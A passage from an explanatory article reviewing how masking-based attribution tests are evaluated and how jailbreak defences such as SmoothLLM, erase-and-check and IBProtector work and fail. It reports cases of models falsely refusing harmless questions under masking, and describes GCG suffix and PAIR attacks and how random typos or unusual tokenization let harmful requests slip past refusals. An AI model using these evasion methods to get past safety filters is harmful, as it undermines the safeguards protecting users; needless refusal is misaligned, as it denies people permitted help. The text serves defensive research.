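Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the gaps harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the diagonal ones 1/12 each and the others 1/6. It then adds a little random noise to disguise the averages. If several neighbouring pixels are missing, ROAD solves for their values together.

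They checked whether the ranking of eight attribution methods depends on the order in which pixels are removed. Removing the most important pixels first should lower accuracy, so a leak that keeps accuracy up makes a method look worse. Removing the least important first should keep accuracy high, so the same leak makes the method look better. With the single-colour filler, one of the four versions of integrated gradients they plotted ranked last of the four in the first test and first in the second. Across all eight methods, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with that filler and 0.61 with the new one.

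Retraining also made much less difference with the new filler. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. ROAD therefore skips retraining, and took 33 seconds to grade one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. The better agreement is encouraging, but two tests can agree because they share a bias.

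Masks in text can also leak the label. Madsen and colleagues describe an attribution that marks "bad" as important only in negative reviews. Masking it there leaves "bad" only in positive reviews, perhaps in "not bad", so the word becomes a reliable sign of a positive review.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found a similar effect in images. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, and ROAR removes those last. But these pixels can be part of the object. In one example, the negative pixels of a handwritten 7 formed a 1. If the altered 7s keep such strokes while the real 1s lose theirs, a new network can learn to classify the strokes as a 7.

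They reproduced the worse-than-random results on three datasets. On handwritten digits, removing 90% of the pixels left an accuracy of 97.02% when the pixels were ranked by integrated gradients and 78.62% when they were picked at random. When they kept the top-ranked 10% instead, integrated gradients gave the highest accuracy on all three datasets. They take this as support for the reversed test, because they expect integrated gradients to win on theoretical grounds. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a leak through the shape of the mask also raises accuracy, which is now the desired result, and because they filled the removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses.

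An older result supports their diagnosis better. Hooker and colleagues also squared the scores before ranking the pixels, which removes the minus signs. This change alone made the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backprop slightly better than random, when they had been worse.

### Blurring the map improves the score

Leaks and surviving clues make good attributions look bad. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, describe an error in the opposite direction. Their starting point is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If someone computes a new signal from an old one and uses nothing else, the new signal can't contain more information about the source. For an attribution map $A$, an image $X$ and a processing step $k$ that uses only the map,

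$$I(Z;\, k(A) \mid X) \le I(Z;\, A \mid X)$$

Here $Z$ stands for the model and the attribution method. Blurring a map therefore cannot add information about the model. If blurring improves the ROAR score, the improvement comes from something else.

An explanation map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. This can be proved with an image of two pixels, each black or white at random, whose label is the colour of the first pixel. Depending on the model, the map names the first or the second pixel as more important, with equal probability. ROAR paints the named pixel black and retrains a classifier, and lower accuracy means a better score. The first pixel survives in half of the cases, so the best possible retrained classifier is right 75% of the time. If a processing step then replaces every map with one that names the first pixel, the label information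 is always erased and accuracy falls to 50%. The score improves even though the map is now the same for every model.

To test real images, they blurred attribution maps slightly with two standard filters, neither of which had access to the image or the network. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of house numbers (SVHN) and a dataset of 200 bird species (CUB-200). With nine kinds of map and three removal levels on each dataset, every filter had 81 chances to improve a score:

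| Test | Gaussian blur | Maximum filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts compare averages over five runs and include some very small differences. The effect was largest for the birds. Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, showed no clear pattern. Smoother maps also tended to score better without added blur. In a linear fit, map smoothness explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy after retraining, depending on the dataset and removal level.

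The inequality doesn't prove that the blurred maps are worse explanations. Smoothing a grainy photograph adds no information either, but it can make a face easier to recognise. If a network responds to a bird's whole head, a blurred map may mark the head better than the scattered dots of a raw gradient, so some of the improved scores could reflect better explanations.

A simpler comparison is harder to explain away. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from the bird photographs, and retrained:

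| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Neither choice depends on the network, yet ROAR rates the rectangle as a far better explanation. A network can often predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not if the neighbours are missing too.

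This casts some doubt on the best-scoring methods in the original study. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. The random control also removed scattered pixels. Part of the gap between 11% and 63.53% may therefore come from the shape of the removed area, but we can't tell how much without a control that removes random blocks.

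### What an auditor can take from a score

A good ROAR score shows that a method picked out information that a new network could not recover from the rest of the input, but not that the original model used that information. Even a random rectangle can score well, so the score is more convincing if the method also beats random masks of a similar shape. Song and colleagues suggest reporting the smoothness of the maps next to the score. They tested only images, so it is unclear whether masking a run of neighbouring words has a comparable effect in text.

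A poor score is even harder to interpret, because a surviving clue or a leak can give a faithful attribution a poor score. The rectangles show that ROAR can also make a method look more faithful than it is, though Madsen and colleagues may be right that leaks can only make it look less faithful.

If the auditor retrained the invented safety filter on prompts with masked words, the new filter might learn to block the dog prompt because of "without anyone noticing". The auditor would learn that the new filter can do without "poison", but not whether the deployed one can. Partly for this reason, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, moved away from retraining and instead fine-tuned the model on masked inputs before anyone relied on it.

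## How do defences that mask or erase parts of a prompt work?

A defender who alters a prompt doesn't know whether it contains an attack, or where. The alteration therefore has to be harmless enough to apply to every prompt.

Defences that mask or erase parts of a prompt began as a response to jailbreaks that add a string of characters to a harmful request. The best-known method for finding such strings, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), repeatedly replaces tokens and keeps the replacements that make the model more likely to start a compliant answer. Finding a single string takes about 256,000 queries, and the result usually looks like gibberish. Because the search tunes the string's exact wording, small changes tend to stop it from working. The request is in ordinary language, which a model can usually understand despite a few typos. Slightly altering the whole prompt should therefore disable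 the string without obscuring the request.

Attacks written in ordinary prose are less fragile because a typo does little to weaken them. In an attack called PAIR, for example, a second language model keeps rewriting the request, often adding a pretext or a role to play, until the target complies.

### Scramble several copies and vote

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured this fragility on two open chat models, Vicuna and Llama 2. GCG's attack success rate, the share of its jailbreak prompts that obtain a harmful answer, was 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Some kinds of random change to 10% of the characters in the added string brought the rate below 1%.

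They built a smoothing defence on this result, which means that it makes several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, alter $q$% of the characters at random. The options are to insert extra characters, to replace scattered characters, or to replace one continuous stretch.
3. Let the model answer every copy, and let a judge decide whether each answer is a jailbreak.
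4. Take a majority vote, and return a randomly chosen answer from the winning side.

The defence comes with a guarantee, which rests on an assumption called $k$-instability. An added string is $k$-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of the string's characters have changed. Let $p$ be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defence then succeeds with probability

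$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, p^t (1-p)^{N-t}$$

The defence succeeds when at least half of the copies of a prompt get a safe answer. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. If each of ten copies has a probability $p$ of getting a safe answer, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time when $p$ is 0.8, but only 15% of the time when $p$ is 0.3.

To find $p$ for scattered replacements, suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ belong to the added string. The defence picks $M$ characters and replaces each with a random one from an alphabet of $v$:

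$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,\,m_S)} \frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}} \sum_{j=k}^{i} \binom{i}{j}\,\frac{(v-1)^{j}}{v^{i}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $i$ of the replacements land in the added string. The inner sum is the chance that at least $k$ of those really change something, since a random character can match the one it replaces. (The published formula has $\binom{M}{i}$ where $\binom{m_S}{i}$ belongs. With that slip, the probabilities don't add up to 1.)

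The attacks on Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the added string. If the defence replaces 10% of the characters, it changes 16, about nine of them in the string. That is enough if $k$ is 5, but a defender can't know $k$ for an attack that nobody has seen.

The proof also assumes that changes to the request make no difference. The definition of $k$-instability covers only prompts in which the added string has changed and the request is intact, but SmoothLLM alters both. In the example, about seven of the 16 replacements are in the request. The proof therefore leaves out the model's reaction to scrambled text, the confound that misleads auditors. This reaction can outweigh the defence's benefit. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that SmoothLLM raised the number of successful attacks on the newer model Phi-4-14b from 24 to 38 out of 100.

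### What scrambling cost in 2023

SmoothLLM worked very well against GCG on the models of 2023. With scattered character replacements and more than six copies of the prompt, the attack success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Against PAIR, with ten copies and 5% of the characters altered, the rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5 and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. These figures are dated, but the contrast between the two attacks fits the idea that attacks written in prose are harder to disrupt.

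The same amount of scrambling also affected ordinary tasks. These are Llama 2's scores on three multiple-choice tests, with ten copies and scattered replacements:

| Test | Guessing | No defence | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50% | 76.7% | 62.1% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 25% | 33.8% | 23.2% |
| ToxiGen (spotting toxic text) | 50% | 51.6% | 46.0% |

Robey and colleagues describe the trade-off as modest and find the scores with and without the defence especially close on OpenBookQA and ToxiGen. But Llama 2 was barely better than guessing on ToxiGen even without the defence, and on OpenBookQA the defence removed its whole advantage over guessing. PIQA is the most informative of the three tests because the model's undefended score there was furthest above guessing. Replacing one continuous stretch of the prompt lowered the PIQA score less, to 67.0%.

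To reduce this drawback, they propose a variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. As written, this rule would undo the defence, because if the altered copies of an attack all lead to refusals, the vote finds no jailbreak and the model answers the original attack. But they report that GCG attacks succeed against this variant only 0% to 2% of the time, so their code presumably follows a different rule.

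They also found that heavier scrambling sometimes raised the attack success rate. When they altered 20% of the characters and used few copies, Llama 2 often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. For GCG, their judge counted any answer as a jailbreak unless it contained a phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so it could record these harmless replies as successful attacks. They call the point at which this starts the "incoherency threshold" and advise keeping $q$ small enough to preserve the prompt's meaning.

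Later smoothing defences are designed to keep the copies of a prompt readable. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) rewrites the copies in ways meant to preserve their meaning, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) scrambles and then repairs them.

### Erase and check every remainder

Deleting text can give a defender a firmer guarantee than scrambling it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure called erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The procedure applies the filter to the full prompt, then to the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ deleted tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the procedure blocks the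 prompt.

Suppose an attacker adds a string $A$ of at most $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request $P$. One of the deletions removes exactly $A$ and leaves $P$, so if the filter flags $P$ on its own, the procedure must block the attack. Writing 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", the theorem states this for a whole collection $H$ of harmful requests:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P + A)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}\big[\text{filter}(P)\big] \quad \text{for all } |A| \le d$$

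So the procedure catches at least as large a share of attacked harmful requests as the filter catches of clean ones. Researchers can measure the filter's share without running an attack. As the filter, Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 clean harmful requests, and DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, caught 100% of 120.

Unlike SmoothLLM's guarantee, this one doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is or how the filter reacts to strange text. It depends on the filter's verdict on one remainder, the attacker's original request, which is normal language. Strange verdicts on the other remainders can only block more prompts. A majority vote would lose this advantage, because a correct verdict on the original request could be outvoted. Kumar and colleagues show that a voting version could guarantee protection only against strings up to half as long as the erase limit.

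The guarantee is limited by where the attacker adds text and how much. To cover a block of text inserted anywhere, the procedure has to try deleting every block of up to $d$ tokens. To cover tokens scattered through the prompt, it has to try deleting every combination of up to $d$ tokens, which took 28 seconds per prompt with a limit of just six. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the request, as PAIR does, because no deletion is sure to restore the original. It also doesn't cover requests that the filter misses even without added text.

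The theorem also doesn't guarantee that harmless prompts will get through. For example, a user might ask, "How can I poison rats without harming my neighbour's dog?" If the procedure deletes "rats without harming", it leaves "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?" The filter would be right to flag that shortened question, but the procedure would then block the harmless original.

False alarms were rare in the experiments. When it deleted from the end of a prompt, the procedure correctly passed at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But ChatGPT had written these prompts, and the published examples are about topics such as Marie Curie and solar energy. Few deletions could make them sound dangerous, so harmless questions about poison or weapons would be a harder test.

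### A filter that learned to expect fragments

The safe prompts averaged about 14 tokens, so an erase limit of 20 reduced many of them to a word or two. To prepare the filters for this, Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear, or too short and incomplete. They also added shortened versions of the safe prompts, labelled "safe", to DistilBERT's training data. They did not add shortened versions of harmful prompts, because part of a harmful request can be harmless.

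DistilBERT performed better than Llama 2 as the number of shortened prompts to check grew. When blocks of up to 30 tokens could be deleted anywhere in the prompt, DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of safe prompts. With Llama 2, the researchers stopped at 12 tokens because its accuracy and speed had deteriorated. They think DistilBERT probably did better because it was trained on shortened prompts. The size of that effect is unknown, because they did not train a DistilBERT filter without the shortened prompts, and DistilBERT also learned from 400 full-length examples each of safe and harmful prompts.

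Every shortened prompt in the filter's training data was safe, so the filter could learn to treat missing text as a sign of safety, much as networks in the retraining tests learned from the shape of a mask. The guarantee still holds, because it depends on a remainder that is a complete request. But the filter's verdict on a harmful fragment is hard to interpret.

Three faster versions of the procedure lack the guarantee and depend more on such verdicts. One checks only a random 30% of the remainders, yet it caught more than 90% of GCG attacks on DistilBERT. The sample includes the clean request only 30% of the time, so most detections must have come from other remainders. These may have been requests with part of the attack still attached, which would be further evidence that the added strings are fragile.

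Another version tries deleting each token in turn, keeps the deletion that raises the harm score most, and repeats. This is the auditor's word-by-word test used as a defence. After nine rounds, it had caught more than 94% of the attacks and wrongly blocked fewer than 4% of safe prompts. A version that uses gradients to choose the deletions caught 76% of the attacks.

### An attribution method used as a defence

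SmoothLLM picks characters at random, and erase-and-check tries every deletion of a given kind. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, train a small language model to choose what to mask. This model, the extractor, gives each token $t$ a score $\pi_t$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. A random draw with these probabilities then produces a mask $M$ of ones and zeros, and the chat model receives

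$$\tilde{X} = M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot \mu$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $\odot$ is token-by-token multiplication, and $\mu$ is a full stop. The defence, called IBProtector, might turn the earlier prompt "How can I poison my neighbour's dog without anyone noticing?" into "How . . poison . neighbour's dog . . noticing?"

The initials stand for information bottleneck, the principle that a good summary $X_{\text{sub}}$ keeps as little of the input as possible while still predicting the desired output $Y$. In terms of mutual information, the goal is to minimize

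$$\alpha\, I(X; X_{\text{sub}}) - I(Y; X_{\text{sub}})$$

For an attack, the desired output is a refusal, and for an ordinary question it is a normal answer. These quantities are too hard to compute for long texts, so the extractor minimizes a substitute:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} + \alpha\,(\mathcal{L}_M + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}})$$

The three parts are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} = -\sum_t \log p(Y_t \mid \tilde{X}, Y_{<t}) + \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big[f(\tilde{X}, Y_{<t}) \,\|\, f(X, Y_{<t})\big]$$

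$$\mathcal{L}_M = \sum_t \Big[\pi_t\,(\log \pi_t - \log r) + (1-\pi_t)\big(\log(1-\pi_t) - \log(1-r)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t |\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t|$$

The first term of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$ rewards masks that make the desired response likely. The second keeps the chat model's predictions $f$ on the masked prompt close to those on the original, using $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. $\mathcal{L}_M$ pulls the scores towards $r$, which sets the rough share of tokens to keep (0.5 by default). $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ discourages scattered masks by penalizing differences between neighbouring scores. $T$ is the number of tokens. The chat model doesn't change.

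This makes IBProtector an attribution method. Liu and colleagues call the $\pi_t$ values "attribution scores" and suggest that the kept tokens can explain what is harmful in a prompt. But the extractor learns which tokens lead to a refusal when full stops replace the others. The scores therefore describe the chat model's response to the masked prompt, and they can't explain why it complied with the original attack.

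The extractor also trains directly on the chat model's reaction to the filler. If a certain pattern of full stops makes refusals more likely, training can reward that pattern whether or not the remaining words are informative. The paper mentions a related risk, that the mask itself signals the answer, and adds the $D_{\text{KL}}$ term partly to prevent it. The term should help, but the paper doesn't test whether the masks still carry such a signal.

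### What counts as a blocked attack

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the extractor on 400 GCG attacks, 400 PAIR attacks and 400 trivia questions, then tested it on 120 new attacks of each type. These were the attack success rates in 2024, on models from 2023:

| Defence | Vicuna-13B, PAIR | Vicuna-13B, GCG | Llama 2 7B, PAIR | Llama 2 7B, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 27.5% |
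| SmoothLLM, one copy | 68.3% | 24.2% | 43.3% | 4.2% |
| IBProtector | 19.2% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 0.8% |

The comparison puts SmoothLLM at a disadvantage because the method relies on a vote across several copies of a prompt, and here it had only one. The PAIR attacks were also fixed in advance. When PAIR could keep rewriting its prompts against the defended model, it succeeded on 52% of 50 requests with Vicuna and 36% with Llama 2, still below the 92% and 52% without a defence.

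Liu and colleagues' 67.5% success rate for PAIR on an undefended Llama 2 is surprisingly high, because Robey and colleagues measured only 4%. Robey and colleagues judged the answers with a trained classifier, whereas Liu and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the same undefended Llama 2 answers at an average of 1.6 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, so many of the "successful" attacks had probably produced harmless answers.

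One of the IBProtector paper's own examples supports this. PAIR's prompt had drifted into a harmless question about how to publicize one's work online, and Llama 2 answered it helpfully. After IBProtector replaced some of the words with full stops, Llama 2 replied that the question was unclear and potentially harmful. The masking led Llama 2 to refuse a harmless question, and the paper presents this as an example of the defence at work.

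### Why a full stop?

Deleting the unwanted tokens would have been simpler, but the extractor learns from gradients, which need something to flow through at every position. Liu and colleagues chose the full stop because the vocabulary of a decoder-only model has no truly meaningless token. They also tried four other fillers. The table shows the success rate of PAIR and the share of 230 trivia questions that the model did not refuse:

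| Filler | Vicuna, PAIR | Vicuna, trivia | Llama 2, PAIR | Llama 2, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 19.2% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 97.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 16.7% | 96.1% | 10.8% | 95.7% |
| Unknown-word token | 12.5% | 92.6% | 8.3% | 92.2% |
| Random token | 2.5% | 89.6% | 1.7% | 67.4% |
| Space | 5.8% | 92.6% | 28.3% | 97.8% |

The GCG attack succeeded less than 2% of the time with every filler. Random tokens gave the best protection against the PAIR attack, but they also made Llama 2 refuse about a third of the trivia questions. The paper suggests that random tokens make the prompt unlike the text the model was trained on. If so, part of the apparent protection comes from the model being unable to answer garbled prompts, whether or not they are harmful. The space was one of the best fillers against PAIR on Vicuna but the worst on Llama 2, so the choice of filler may need to vary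 by model.

They conclude from a statistical test that the choice of filler has no significant effect ($p = 0.54$). But the test ranks the fillers across all measures together, including attack success and willingness to answer trivia. A filler that does well on one and badly on the other gets an average rank, which hides the trade-off shown in the table. They chose the full stop because it did the least harm to ordinary questions, although the space did slightly better on Llama 2.

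A lower $r$ also makes the extractor replace more of the prompt, and the model starts to give answers like "I'm sorry, but it's unclear...", which count as blocked attacks because they contain "I'm sorry". The confused replies to SmoothLLM's scrambled prompts contained no apology and counted as jailbreaks. Both scores therefore depend partly on whether a confused reply includes an apology.

The trivia scores have the same weakness, because they count any reply without a refusal phrase, even if it is wrong. The 97% for Llama 2 shows that it rarely refused a masked question, but it may have answered some incorrectly.

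An extractor trained for one chat model can also protect another. In tests with PAIR attacks, the extractor trained on Vicuna-13B lowered attack success on several other models, including GPT-4. But Liu and colleagues warn that the filling may be off-distribution for a model that wasn't used to train the extractor. They propose adapting the extractor with reinforcement learning, which needs only the other model's answers, but they did not test this.

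## When does masking a prompt mislead a safety filter?

A defence that alters every prompt can disturb the cues that trigger a refusal, and so miss an attack that the model would otherwise have refused. It can also damage a harmless request so badly that the model refuses or misreads it. The invented filter made the first mistake with the masked dog prompt.

Chat models are prone to missing attacks of this kind because their pretraining covers a vast amount of text, including plenty of typos and broken sentences, while their refusal training uses far fewer examples, most of which are probably well written. A model may therefore still correctly interpret a damaged request that no longer triggers a refusal. Researchers call this mismatched generalization.

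### Why a vote can make things worse

The vote in a smoothing defence averages out errors that differ from copy to copy, such as an unlucky change to one important word, but not a shift that affects all the copies.

Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful prompt 60% of the time. If altering the prompt doesn't affect that chance, a majority of 11 copies leads to a refusal about 75% of the time. If the alteration lowers the chance to 45% per copy, the figure is about 37%, so the defended model refuses less often than the model did on its own. With more copies, the gap widens:

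| Chance of refusal per copy | 1 copy | 11 copies | 101 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.45 | 45% | 37% | 16% |

The random characters differ from copy to copy, but every copy contains some. If the model reacts to random characters in general, it errs in the same direction on every copy.

The harm is limited to borderline prompts. If the chance of refusal falls by the same 15 points, but from 0.99 to 0.84, a majority of 11 copies still refuses more than 99% of the time. A model that refuses firmly can therefore keep refusing after a shift that would undo a weaker model's refusals.

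Erase-and-check, which blocks a prompt if the filter flags either the prompt or any shortened version as harmful, avoids this problem but is more likely to block harmless prompts. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, checking a prompt and 20 shortened versions gives a 19% chance of a false alarm. The real figure is probably lower because the versions overlap heavily, so the errors are not independent.

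### Eleven of thirty

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six defences in *Breaking the Assumptions*, published in August 2026. They gave six open-weight models 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts were fluent prose and contained no gibberish strings for a defence to disrupt. The researchers used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to label the models' answers, and three people checked some of the labels.

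One of the defences monitors whole conversations, so they tested it separately on attacks spread over several messages. The other five make 30 pairs of a model and a defence. Besides SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, they are self-denoised smoothing, which masks 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps, semantic smoothing, which rewrites the prompt, and a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable. These were the attack success rates, in percent:

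| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised | Semantic | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 11.5 |

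No defence lowered the average by more than 2.7 points, and the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence. In 11 of the 30 pairs, the defended model did worse than the same model with no defence.

That count makes the defences look more harmful than they were. Without a defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, so their rates could only stay at zero or rise. These models account for seven of the 11 increases. In the ten pairs where the rate could move either way, it fell in six and rose in four.

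Five of the 11 increases are also hard to attribute to the defence. As published, erase-and-check and the perplexity filter only decide whether to block a prompt. The model receives either the original text or nothing, so neither defence should make it comply more often. Yet Gemma's attack success rate rose from 0% to 5% under the perplexity filter. The filter's perplexity test flagged no prompts, although a second rule blocked some.

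DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 11% under erase-and-check is too large to be ordinary chance. Perhaps something else changed between the runs, or the audit's version of the defence worked differently from the published one. Pratap and colleagues report 91 successful attacks in which every shortened version of the prompt counted as unsafe. The published procedure would have blocked all of them, since it blocks a prompt if even one shortened version counts as unsafe. Erase-and-check doesn't alter the prompt the model receives, yet it appeared to raise the rate by 11 points, so a rise of 14 points elsewhere in the table needs careful checking.

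### What happened to Phi-4?

Phi-4 had the largest increase in the table, 14 points under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the random characters left the meaning of the attacks intact but disturbed the surface features that Phi-4's refusals depend on. This would lead a model to comply if its refusals were already borderline, but not if they were firm. They did not test this hypothesis.

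Their statistical test gives $p \approx 0.03$, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the defence had no effect. But they made 30 comparisons and did not correct for this. Only ten pairs could move either way, but even ten independent tests would produce at least one result this extreme about 28% of the time by chance.

The test also doesn't account for both conditions using the same 100 prompts, so the evidence could be stronger or weaker than it looks. It would be strong if 14 prompts switched from refusal to compliance and none switched back ($p \approx 0.0001$), but weak if 34 switched to compliance and 20 switched back ($p \approx 0.08$). Both cases give the same net change, so we can't tell them apart from the published rates.

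A single answer also doesn't reliably show how a model handles a borderline prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the amount of randomness in the answers. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) on different runs. Requests that models complied with more often also had less stable labels.

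This matters for Phi-4 because the undefended rate comes from one answer per prompt, while the SmoothLLM rate comes from a vote over ten answers. If Phi-4 refuses some prompts slightly less than half of the time, voting could raise its attack success rate even without scrambling. The audit did not include a vote over unaltered copies, so this explanation remains possible.

The automated judge may also cause errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that such judges become less reliable when the attack or the model changes, and scrambled prompts can produce unusual answers. SmoothLLM also uses a judge for its vote, so a judge's mistake could affect the defence as well as the score.

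Finally, the random characters may have changed the meaning of the request by hiding a word that made its purpose obvious. If the model then answers the vaguer question, it hasn't necessarily lost its refusal cues.

The rest of Phi-4's row gives the hypothesis some support. All three defences that change the text raised Phi-4's rate, and the two that only block prompts lowered it. But semantic smoothing produces fluent text, so unfamiliar characters can't explain the increase with that defence. Pratap and colleagues suggest that a rewrite sometimes expresses a request in a form the model never learned to refuse.

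Granite's results are also mixed. Its rate fell under four of the five defences, and its drop from 56% to 28% under self-denoised smoothing is the strongest statistical result for either model ($p < 0.001$). Pratap and colleagues think the masking sometimes removed enough of a role-play scenario to weaken the attack. Altering a prompt can therefore disrupt the attack as well as the refusal, and which effect is larger may differ between models. The researchers are less optimistic about self-denoised smoothing in general, because a model that fills the gaps in a fluent attack will tend to reconstruct it.

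### The same text in different tokens

Better evidence for the hypothesis comes from an experiment that left the text unchanged. A tokenizer normally splits a given text into tokens in one fixed way, although many other splits would spell out the same letters. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) gave the open model OLMo-2-7B harmful requests split into tokens in unusual ways.

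The model gave no unsafe answers when the text was divided normally, but it gave them on 22.8% of attempts when the text was divided in random, unusual ways. A change in meaning can't explain this difference, at least if that means information was missing from the text.

Wolf and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's internal activity. It recognised every harmful request with the normal division into tokens but only 60% with random divisions. The accuracy of a second probe, which identified the topic of a request, fell from 76% to 57%. The unusual tokens therefore also disturbed the model's representation of the topic, though the probe still did much better than always guessing the most common topic, which would have been right 35% of the time.

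A further test used requests that the model had answered when they were split into tokens in ways chosen to weaken its refusals. Adding the missing refusal signal back into the model's internal activity made it refuse 79% of these requests. A random signal of the same strength produced no refusals. This suggests that the model could still refuse, but that the unfamiliar tokens had failed to trigger a refusal.

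Random typos had a similar effect, with a few character substitutions raising the rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5% on 200 harmful requests. This result is easier to interpret than Phi-4's because the requests contained no jailbreak to disrupt and no vote was involved. However, typos change the text and might hide a word.

An older experiment found smaller and less consistent effects. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested random token divisions as a defence, including on harmful requests with no attack string attached. The success rate of these requests rose from 6% to 11% on Vicuna and from 31% to 33% on Guanaco, but fell from 78% to 73% on Falcon. OLMo 3.1, a larger and newer relative of the model that Wolf and colleagues tested, complied with none of the audit's 100 prompts under SmoothLLM. Disturbing refusal cues is therefore a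 problem in at least one model and a plausible explanation for Phi-4's results, but some models seem to resist the disturbance.

### What happens to harmless requests?

There is much less evidence on false refusals. The audit tested the five single-prompt defences only on harmful requests. The closest measurement is still from Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that using random tokens as filler made Llama 2 refuse about a third of trivia questions.

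More recent work mostly measures accuracy. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report that an undefended Llama 3 scored 96.5% on harmless tasks. The score fell to 89.2% with self-denoised smoothing, 88.5% with erase-and-check and 74.3% with SmoothLLM. It isn't clear what these scores measure, because the paper describes the test as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but elsewhere gives MMLU scores of at most 68.3% for Llama 3 under its own defence. The paper also promotes a method that competes with the three it tested.

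That method hides random tokens with an attention mask, and its MMLU results show how much masking can damage harmless questions. Accuracy was 68.3% with 90% of the tokens kept, 65.8% with half kept and 34.2% with a tenth kept. Guessing would give 25%. Cheng and colleagues had trained this model on masked prompts, so an ordinary model would probably score lower with half or a tenth of the tokens kept.

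An accuracy score doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers, but they affect users differently. A user can rephrase a question after a refusal but may not notice that a confident answer is based on a misreading of the question.

The measured rate of false refusals also depends on the test questions. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes two defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, maths and coding tasks on average. On harmless questions designed to resemble dangerous ones, they raised the refusal rate from the undefended model's 12% by 8 and 16 percentage points. Neither defence uses masking, so these rates don't apply to masking defences, but those need the same test.

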